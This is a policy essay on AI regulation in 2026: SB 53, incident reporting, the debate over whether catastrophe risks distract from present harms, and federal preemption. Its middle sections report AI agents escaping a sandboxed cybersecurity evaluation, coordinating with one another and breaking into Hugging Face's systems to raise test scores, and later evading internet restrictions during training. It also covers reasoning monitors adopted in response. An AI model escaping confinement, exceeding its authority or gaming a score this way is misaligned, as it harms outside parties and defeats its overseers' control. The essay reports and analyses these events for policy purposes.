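EFF objects to the platforms' removal duty, which it considers a threat to free expression, privacy and due process. A platform that has 48 hours to decide, and faces a penalty only for leaving an image up, will tend to delete the image before checking it. Everyone agreed about the harm, but not about what to require of companies that host the images and didn't make them.

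Whether companion chatbots cause harm is disputed. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, who heavily used a role-playing chatbot from Character.ai, died by suicide. Google and Character.ai agreed in January 2026 to settle her lawsuit, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, so no court ruled on what part the chatbot had played. California's legislators passed SB 243 before the settlement, based on evidence of the second of the five grades, in which harm is observed but its cause is disputed.

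The duties lawmakers chose would do little harm if chatbots turn out to be blameless. An operator must refer users who mention suicide to a crisis service and, from July 2027, must report the number of referrals to the state each year. These reports are a start on the long-term measurement that nobody arranged for leaded petrol, although a count of referrals won't show whether the chatbot made anyone worse.

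Bloomberg reported in 2021 that Amazon was using software to dismiss delivery drivers with little human involvement. A California bill, SB 7, would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire workers, but Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, objecting that its notification requirements were unfocused. By then the state's privacy agency had adopted the rules in the table, which address some of the same practices. Employers can't avoid these rules by having a manager approve the software's choice without reviewing it.

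The chatbot and firing rules are ex ante rules, meant to prevent familiar harms. Ifeoma Ajunwa, an employment law scholar, would like more of them, and complains in Harvard Gazette's *Where better than universities?* (2026) that American law is "obsessed with ex post enforcement".

### What SB 53 changes

Brooks judges any new rule by which behaviour it changes. The legislators concede in SB 53's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them report consistently. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), that the bill sets no particular standards and requires developers only to explain their own practice.

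Still, it changes several things that developers were already doing in 2025:

- **When they publish.** Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published a safety report about three weeks later. For a model above the threshold, the report now has to come out by the day of release.
- **Whether they keep their promises.** A large developer must comply with its own framework. It may still rewrite the framework, but it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.
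- **What they tell the state about unreleased models.** Every three months or so, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally.
- **How they treat staff.** A developer may not use contracts or retaliation to stop employees who work on serious risks from warning the authorities.

SB 53 passes the test by regulating the people who build AI systems, since all of this applied to existing companies from the first day. The law leaves open what a future system will look like.

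The incentives are weaker than the list of duties suggests. For a company that earns $500 million a year, the maximum penalty is 0.2% of revenue, and for the biggest developers it is a much smaller share. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model has to report incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risk, but faces no fine under that clause if it doesn't. Because a developer must follow whatever it writes in its framework, it also has a reason to write something vague.

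SB 53 closed SB 1047's loophole for information that people could also get from smaller models. It doesn't count foundation models (the general-purpose models on which companies build products) as another source of the information, so a developer can't excuse a chatbot's output on the grounds that another chatbot provides the same information.

In other respects SB 53 is narrower. A "catastrophic risk" is a risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, expert help from the model is enough. But a cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal used a model to plan an attack on a power grid and directed each step himself, the attack would probably fall outside the definition. SB 1047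 would have counted such an attack if the model had given precise instructions for it.

SB 53 is also harder to correct than SB 1047 would have been. SB 1047 would have let an agency reset the compute thresholds. Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes to the definition of a frontier model each year from January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

### From an incident to the regulator

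Incident reporting is the duty most likely to produce new evidence. Under SB 53 it works like this:

1. A developer discovers a "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model. It has 15 days to tell Cal OES, or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
2. Cal OES reviews the report. Members of the public can send in reports too.
3. Cal OES or the attorney general may pass the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency.
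4. The public can't obtain the report through a records request. Even the copies that go to legislators may have redactions, as CalMatters (2025) points out.
5. Starting on 1 January 2027, Cal OES publishes nothing about individual cases but sends the legislature and governor an annual summary, with the incidents anonymised and added together.

The first real test of the reporting process did not get past step 1. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity evaluation. At a hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of the emergency services office said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

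The definition shows why. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident involve death, bodily injury or harm on the scale of a catastrophe. The fourth requires no injury, but the model must have deceived its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count. The legislators had asked for reports mainly on events that the public would hear about anyway, and set strict conditions for reporting near misses, from which a regulator could learn the most. Aviation regulators, by contrast, collect reports of near misses because crashes are too rare to learn from.

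For the same reason, an empty first summary in 2027 wouldn't mean that nothing happened in 2026. The summary will be the first official evidence of how the reporting duty works. New York will get reports sooner because of its 72-hour deadline, but only about events that meet the state's definition.

Technology blogger Goryachev reports that OpenAI later asked California to strengthen SB 53 because of the break-in. According to the AI Central newsletter article *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, Newsom signed two more bills in September that created the first state framework for independent AI audits. If so, California revised its approach within a year of SB 53, much as Collingridge would have advised.

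### Does talk of catastrophe divert attention?

Some people think laws like SB 53 are worse than useless because they draw attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. This argument became prominent in spring 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a pause. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had written an influential paper on the dangers of large language models, replied within days in a joint statement. They accused the letter's signatories of dwelling on hypothetical risks while ignoring exploited workers, the rapid spread of synthetic media, and the power that a few companies were accumulating.

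That summer, Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* listed wrongful arrests, expanding surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography as the real threat. It called for regulation based on science "that investigates real harms".

The argument is that public and political attention is limited, and claims about the end of humanity attract a lot of it. AI companies are said to benefit, because such claims make their products sound powerful and lead to rules about the future that cost little now. On this view, people who suffer from today's systems get less protection as a result.

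By autumn 2026 critics had more support for the third step, because the companies were asking for catastrophe laws. AI Central argues that the companies whose engineering caused the July break-in largely wrote the political response to it. It also warns that audits and similar duties suit large companies with legal departments and burden smaller ones that release open models. Both points deserve attention, but they concern who writes the rules, and a company can profit from a rule that is also a good idea, as Volvo presumably did from seat belt rules.

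Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* attacks a draft federal bill that Anthropic supports, treating the bill's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries as permission to harm up to 50 people. SB 53 uses nearly the same figure but gives no such permission, because a company whose product kills one person can still be held liable under ordinary law. The column does touch on a real gap, since a model that harmed thousands of people one at a time would not meet the definition of "catastrophic risk", which requires a single incident.

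Truthout's *AI Techno-Utopianism and Doomsday Threats Distract From Big Tech’s Current Harms* makes the broadest version of the claim. It describes months of panic about superintelligence that led to little legislative action, while companies kept extending surveillance and other products falsely sold as intelligent. But if panic about catastrophe led to few laws of any kind, laws about catastrophe can't have crowded out the others. Truthout attributes the inaction to lawmakers' fear of losing ground to China.

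### What survey experiments found

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the second and fourth steps on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, in the journal PNAS. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read headlines about its immediate effects on society or about its benefits. All then rated how much various harms from AI worried them.

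Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe increased their concern about it but didn't reduce their concern about immediate harms.

This is good evidence against the claim that people can worry about only one kind of AI risk at a time. The sample was large, and the headlines were randomly assigned, so they must have caused the difference in concern. But participants saw only a few headlines in a survey, so the experiments can't show what happens after three years of such headlines, or whether newspapers drop one story to make room for another.

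They also measured concern, whereas the critics are mostly talking about legislators' time, which is more limited. A participant can rate five harms as very worrying, and a high score for one doesn't lower the others. But if a committee chair with four hearing days left gives two of them to a frontier model bill, she has two fewer for a bill on tenant screening. A better test would count the hearings, staff hours and votes that a legislature gave to discrimination before and after it took up a frontier bill, and compare them with the figures for similar legislatures that never did.

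### What legislators did with their time

The record of laws passed is cruder evidence, but it is at least about legislators. The one significant AI law Congress enacted in 2025, the Take It Down Act, concerns one of the four harms on Scientific American's list. In the states, Branch and Beller found bipartisan laws on election deepfakes, algorithmic discrimination, consumer scams and the use of AI in health care and education (*Expert Predictions on What's at Stake in AI Policy in 2026*, 2026). California enacted more than a dozen AI laws in 2025, and SB 53 was only one of them, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025).

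Some of the same politicians work on both kinds of law. The Republican senator Josh Hawley sponsored the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to give the Energy Department detailed information about frontier models before releasing them. The Democrat Richard Blumenthal co-sponsored both, as Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) reports. In Utah, a single bill by the Republican Doug Fiefia would have required large developers to publish a public safety plan and, for popular chatbots, a child protection plan.

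The law professor Lawrence Lessig had defended SB 1047 on the same grounds as Wiener, arguing in The Nation (2024) that nobody rejects a bill about wildfires because it does nothing about floods.

This evidence doesn't prove that catastrophe bills displaced no other laws, because nobody can count the laws that legislators would have passed without them. Amina Fazlullah of the children's media group Common Sense Media, an expert whom Branch and Beller consulted, thought that the state bills of 2025 had focused on existential risk and basic safeguards, and that legislators needed to go further to protect children.

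Where laws about present harms failed, though, the reason was usually industry opposition. *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis* (MacCleery, 2026) reports that Colorado's AI Act, the first comprehensive state law of its kind, lost its duty of care, its ban on algorithmic discrimination and its impact assessments after more than 150 industry lobbyists worked against it. MacCleery advocates regulation. On her account, the law's opponents were companies that didn't want to comply, and fear of superintelligence had little to do with it.

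Enthusiasm about AI's benefits may distract from its present harms more than fear of extinction does. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) analysed the reports of all 18 state AI committees that had published one. The committees consistently gave AI's benefits more weight than its risks, and most of their discussion of risks was cursory. These reports are only part of what legislators read, but they suggest that present harms get too little attention even where nobody is talking about extinction.

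A federal law on catastrophic AI risks could definitely harm present victims in one way, by preempting, or overriding, state laws that protect them. In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft bill on frontier AI that would have preempted state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The same draft would have had a federal centre develop voluntary standards for frontier models. If the preemption covered state laws on discrimination or chatbots, people would lose existing legal protection in exchange for voluntary standards against future disasters. They would lose it even if concern about those disasters drew no attention away from present harms, and the way to prevent this is to read the preemption clause closely.

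### Following the harm

A proposal of October 2026 tries to get away from sorting laws by technology or by date. The legal scholar who wrote *How Should AI Be Regulated?* argues that American rules form a patchwork because each one addresses a particular technology, such as deepfakes. Legislators should start instead from the interests that the law protects, and then work out which duties each organisation needs to have. The article lists four such interests:

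- privacy, which suffers when AI systems improperly collect or disclose personal information;
- autonomy, when they exploit a person's weaknesses or encourage unhealthy dependence;
- equality, when they discriminate;
- safety, when they cause physical, psychological or security harm.

A legislature could start from the interest in safety that Garcia's son and a power company's customers share. One statute could then cover both a chatbot that encourages self-harm and a model that can attack the grid. It could require the developer to test the model, the chatbot company to watch for users in crisis, and the power company to strengthen its defences. The EU's first draft assigned duties badly by giving them to whoever had chosen a system's purpose. A law based on interests would also depend less on a definition of AI, and would go out of date more slowly for the same reason that the Take It Down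 Act should.

The proposal removes the choice between two lists of harms, but not the harder choice about timing. An AI system can "threaten" an interest long before it damages one, so legislators still have to decide how much evidence of a threat should trigger a duty. If they wait until someone's safety has suffered, they have an ex post rule. If a test result is enough, they have something like SB 53 and need to specify which tests and what score. The interests are also so broad that nearly any app people enjoy could be said to encourage dependence, and a company needs to know where the limit is before it can comply.

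Rules about risk also favour harms that are easy to count. Starting from interests could help, because a right to equal treatment doesn't depend on anyone quantifying the damage. Migineishvili and colleagues cite the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who documents how regulation that tries to anticipate and reduce risks can overlook those that are hardest to quantify, and is based on the assumption that people will adopt the technology.

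Regulators would still need to know how often AI harms each interest. Esmer and Ozel (2026), in *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, propose a standardised system for tracking AI's harms, with independent verification. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* argues that preventing harm requires knowing how it happens in practice, and draws on a database of hundreds of real incidents. Such data would be most useful for chatbots and hiring software, but it can't cover harms that haven't happened yet, such as a blackout caused by AI.

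### The federal position in December 2026

The federal government has put more effort into limiting state AI laws than into writing its own. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court. The order also denies some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous", as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains.

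An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so SB 53 and SB 243 took effect three weeks later as planned. But the order directed officials to draft a federal law that would preempt state AI laws, except those on child safety. The administration was therefore much more willing to let states protect children from chatbots than to let them regulate frontier developers.

In February 2026, the White House told Utah's senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee with no votes against it, but it died in the Senate. In March, the White House published a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", with no new regulator.

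After the break-in at Hugging Face, the administration turned to voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force and attaches no consequence to a breach.

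If a company included its promise of an outside auditor in the safety framework it publishes under SB 53, breaking that promise would violate California law and could cost the company up to $1 million. Companies don't have to include it, and their lawyers have probably noticed the risk of doing so.

The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as SB 53. As introduced, it would have stopped states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the core of SB 53 and of Fiefia's bill. A separate clause would have preserved state rules that protect minors, so the limits would again have fallen mainly on the frontier laws.

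Trahan has since changed her position, and on 19 November she published an outline that would make the federal rules a minimum and leave stricter state laws in force. Her new version would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December.

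His agreement may matter less from January 2027, when the Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, which they won in November's elections. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects them to press for rules on frontier models, but Trump can still veto whatever they pass.

*Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* (Schonander and MacCarthy, 2026) proposes that Congress pass one statute on frontier models and catastrophic risk and another on consumer harms. At a debate on 1 December, Fiefia said that states should handle deepfakes, fraud and children's safety, and that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

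His division makes sense in principle, because a blackout can cross state borders and a developer can't easily train separate models for Utah and Ohio. But it depends on Congress doing its share, and Congress has so far passed no law that binds frontier developers. Fiefia himself plans to reintroduce his Utah bill in 2027, including its provisions on incident reports.

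## The incidents of 2026 and what counts as a demonstrated harm

The break-in at Hugging Face fell below California's reporting threshold, but it is probably the best-documented case so far of AI agents harming somebody outside the company that built them. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to work through a long task on its own. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, OpenAI (2026) called the break-in a "warning shot" because its agents had taken dangerous actions that no human directed.

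### Hugging Face, July 2026

In early July OpenAI was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could find and exploit weaknesses in software. To measure their full ability, it left off the safeguards it builds into its products and relied on an isolated computing environment to keep the agents off the internet. The agents got out and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, looking for material to help with their test problems. Ninety-three percent of the problems they discussed with one another came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved.

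OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, and obtained credentials, a limited amount of internal data and four private code repositories. They also copied some private test data to a publicly readable page and got into an application that a customer of another cloud company was running. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data or its products. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's post-mortem, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

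This is damage to property and rights, and OpenAI has traced it to its own agents, so it counts as a demonstrated harm. The harm is small, and it didn't even raise the agents' test scores. Most of the agents already had the right answer, but they had found a public paper suggesting that a right answer alone might not count. OpenAI's version of the test never checked how they got the answer.

The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated separately. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, METR (August 2026) reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. But OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026).

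Much of what matters for regulation happened before that week, and the public knows about it mainly through OpenAI. On 8 May an agent tried to get around its internet restrictions while working on a spreadsheet. Later that month an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the same kind of activity, and the people on call advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI closed the gaps it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, but the agents reached the internet again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this as a failure to act on several warnings.

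Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI linked the breach to its own agents only on 20 July, after it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials. Hugging Face had already cancelled them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

### Other intrusions during testing and training

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. The earliest breach was in April, about three months before the public heard of it. One model's malicious software package ran on 15 systems, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, so the problem wasn't limited to OpenAI.

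OpenAI had another failure after tightening its controls. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past the internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). The Associated Press reported the same month that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer.

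### The attack on Britain's pensions ministry

On 26 November the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays British pensions and benefits, detected a cyber-attack and took its online services down as a precaution. Four days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that "we are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack". His office said only that the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI had been used. Burnham didn't explain whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*).

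The Department for Work and Pensions said in *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* that regular payments were continuing as normal and that it had no evidence of losing customers' data. It restored Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, first. State pension and child maintenance accounts followed a week after the attack, according to LBC's *State pensions and child maintenance back online after cyber attack on DWP*. On 3 December a minister told an MP in a written answer that the department had not estimated the cost (UK Parliament, *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026).

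The disruption is certain, but AI's role in it is inferred from how fast the attackers moved. The government has not named the attackers or their tools.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the centre found that attackers were exploiting old weaknesses and that the tools gave them no ability that ordinary attackers lacked. But the attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper. A strict marginal-risk test that measures only a single attacker's new abilities would miss this added risk, which comes from how many attacks people can afford to make.

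Burnham said the centre had received more reports of such attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of the increase may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI.

### Where current risks stand

The table places the main risks on the scale of evidence that runs from harm observed (1) to harm argued from theory alone (5).

| Risk | One result | Grade |
|---|---|---|
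| Fake intimate images | Identifiable victims since at least 2017 | 1 |
| Agents acting outside their authority | The break-in at Hugging Face | 1 |
| Suicides that families blame on chatbots | A settlement in the Garcia case, with no ruling on the cause | 2 |
| Criminals attacking with AI's help | The ministry's services offline for days | 2 |
| Job losses | Fewer young people in the most exposed occupations | 2 |
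| Advanced hacking ability | Simulated attacks in British government tests | 3 |
| Help for beginners with biological weapons | No clear benefit in a trial with 2025 models | 3, negative |
| Loss of control on a catastrophic scale | Forecasts that abilities will outrun oversight | 4 to 5 |

In its hacking tests, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the length of task AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had lowered that estimate to under five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. In September, The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reported that an early version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the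 two models behind the July break-in.

The biology evidence points the other way, but it is older. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 beginners attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Some could use AI models and the rest had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core task, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. Those percentages represent about four and five people, so the trial could detect only a large effect.

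The trial can't show what later models can do, or how much they help people with more training. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic still judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. How much of this gap AI caused is still debatable.

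Nobody has observed a catastrophic loss of control, but the break-in at Hugging Face establishes some of the steps in the argument that one could happen, since agents escaped confinement, pooled their work and attacked outsiders. The AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham in November that AI abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". He read the passage to MPs, and LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* quotes it. The institute said it was highly uncertain about this.

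### Were the early warnings right?

In Musk's 2017 story about the share portfolio, an AI hacks an airline to reach its goal. Nine years later, OpenAI's agents did something very similar when they hacked an unrelated company to solve their test problems. OpenAI illustrates the behaviour with the boat-racing program that Klein cited in 2023. People who reasoned that a system rewarded for a score would find harmful ways to raise it were right about the mechanism years before they had much evidence.

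They were less accurate about what would follow. In Musk's scenario an AI nearly starts a war, whereas the real agents got in one another's way and some refused to take part. One wrote, "clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not." Musk also predicted that a government that reacted to events would react too late, but in July it would still have had time, because the damage was limited and the companies could repair it. The incidents therefore support taking the mechanism seriously, but they are weak evidence about how large the eventual harm will be.

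### Old risks and old laws

A Breakthrough Journal essay by long-standing critics of environmental alarmism draws a calmer conclusion. It describes AI models as powerful tools that people can misuse, with risks much like older ones. It attributes the Hugging Face attack to impossible tasks, huge computing budgets, a poorly secured test environment and training that had rewarded undetected cheating. This closely matches OpenAI's findings, although OpenAI also uses the term "misalignment", which the essay rejects as incoherent. The disagreement is largely about that word, since on either account training had produced a system that would attack somebody else's computers to improve its score.

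From what is known so far, the attack on the pensions ministry fits their view well, though the NCSC's findings on old weaknesses fit it better.

Their claim that every prominent incident involved models in settings "explicitly designed to test their limits" is harder to accept. It is true of the July break-in, and OpenAI found that its production settings can make such behaviour more than a hundred times rarer. But the first attempts to get online in May happened during ordinary training, on tasks such as filling in a spreadsheet, and the September bypass also happened during ordinary training.

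The essay compares these episodes to test flights, which push an aircraft to extremes to find out how it fails. The comparison is fair, but it supports regulation. American rules allow test flights only over open water or thinly populated areas with light air traffic, to protect those who, like Hugging Face, never agreed to be part of a test.

Jared Whitley, a columnist for Townhall, goes further and argues that existing law is probably enough. Computer-crime law covers the attack on the ministry. Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 forbids unauthorised access whatever tool the attacker uses, so Parliament needs no new offence for hacking with AI, though prosecutors must first find the attackers.

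The law fits the Hugging Face break-in much less well. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally enter a computer without authorisation. Robert Morris lost his appeal in 1991 because prosecutors had to prove only that he meant to gain access, not that he meant to cause damage. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended even the unauthorised access. A court can't convict an AI agent, although one agent generated the words "arguably unauthorized" about the attack.

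Victims can also sue under the Act, but it excludes claims for the negligent design of software. Hugging Face would have to rely on ordinary negligence law, and a court would have to decide what precautions a careful developer takes when testing such models. Existing law therefore prohibited the conduct but did not clearly make anyone legally responsible for it. Driverless cars had already exposed this gap in Brooks's advice.

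### Waiting for measured effects

Mani Basharzad, a research associate at the Institute of Economic Affairs in London, thinks governments respond too much to what AI could do and too little to what it is doing. "We should do nothing about AI," he says, according to a sympathetic column in Townhall. He was responding to *We Must Act Now*, an open letter whose signatories include the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Tyler Cowen. The column argues that governments should monitor the data as it accumulates and then address the problems that prove real.

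This position is reasonable for jobs, because unemployment usually builds up over months, statistical agencies already measure it, and a legislature can extend benefits or training after the figures change. Basharzad quotes the economist John Cochrane as saying that AI is everywhere "except in productivity and labor statistics". The gap for young workers suggests that AI's effects are starting to appear in employment statistics, but the gap is far smaller than the mass displacement that some people predicted.

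Waiting to measure the harm before acting works badly for attacks. The British ministry took its services offline on the day it detected the intruder, before it had measured any harm, and a week later it still had no figure for the cost. If it had waited for one, the intruder might have stayed in its systems for that week.

Governments may also not get the data they are supposed to watch. The details of OpenAI's ignored warnings in May and June are public because OpenAI decided to publish them. A government that did nothing would not require companies to report such cases, so it would learn about the next one only if a company chose to tell it or a victim noticed.

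### Cheap failures and how fast people responded

A better defence of waiting to regulate, in line with Gans's model of learning by use, is that it lets early failures reveal weaknesses while the damage is still small. In July, one such failure revealed a serious weakness and led to some stolen data and a lot of repair work.

In response to the break-in, OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning (training by reward) or in evaluations. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI calculates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

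Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April and blocked most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default, according to Fortune (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it also said it had halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

| Event | What the company or ministry did | What politicians did |
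|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in, 11–13 July | Began stopping the tests on 19 July, disclosed its role on 21 July, announced a two-week pause in some training on 18 August | A Senate inquiry and a voluntary White House accord, both in September |
| Anthropic's intrusions, from April | Disclosed three on 30 July and announced pauses on 31 August | The same accord |
| OpenAI agent evades internet controls, 20 September | Stopped the run, announced a wider pause by 25 September, then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The same accord |
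| Attack on the pensions ministry, 26 November | Services offline the same day, several restored within a week | Two reviews and a new Cabinet committee by 30 November |

Milder harms did come first, as Brooks expected. But his argument also depends on people responding in time, and the record on that is mixed. The mildest failures happened inside OpenAI in May and June and hurt nobody outside the company. They didn't lead OpenAI to prevent the break-in, because the staff who saw them either didn't understand what they meant or didn't tell those who could have stopped the tests. The September bypass came less than a month after OpenAI had restarted its largest planned training run. OpenAI reacted much faster that time, which is some evidence of learning but doesn't show that the problem is solved.

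American politicians mostly responded with inquiries and promises. The main exception is California's audit bills of September, which were ready so soon partly because the state already had a law to build on. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree. The comparison is a little unfair to Britain, where Burnham announced his committee within four days. He also already had the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government had introduced a year earlier and which would make providers of essential services such as health, energy and water report serious attacks within 24 hours.

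That bill would help with an attack on a power grid, whether a person or an AI carried it out, but it places duties on the potential victims and their suppliers. Burnham also proposed an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", under which AI developers would disclose risks, report incidents quickly and let independent experts check their work. He hopes to secure it during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

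The day Burnham spoke, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model from November to January. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, published by WPXI. The delay was therefore a precaution rather than a response to harm. A few weeks earlier, METR had estimated from Anthropic's internal data and staff interviews that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, largely with the help of AI.

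Anthropic is using the time to move more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and to protect its models from theft, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It has paused the general release of new frontier models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on later ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. How Anthropic uses the time matters because, in the model from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a slowdown helps only if safety research makes progress during it.

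Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors didn't seem to mind, and Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. But the delay is voluntary, so it doesn't bind Anthropic's rivals, and Anthropic can end it at any time. Amodei wants a law under which regulators could block a model's release, and even its training or internal use, if they judged the risk unacceptable. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, had told Fortune after the summer's pauses that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".
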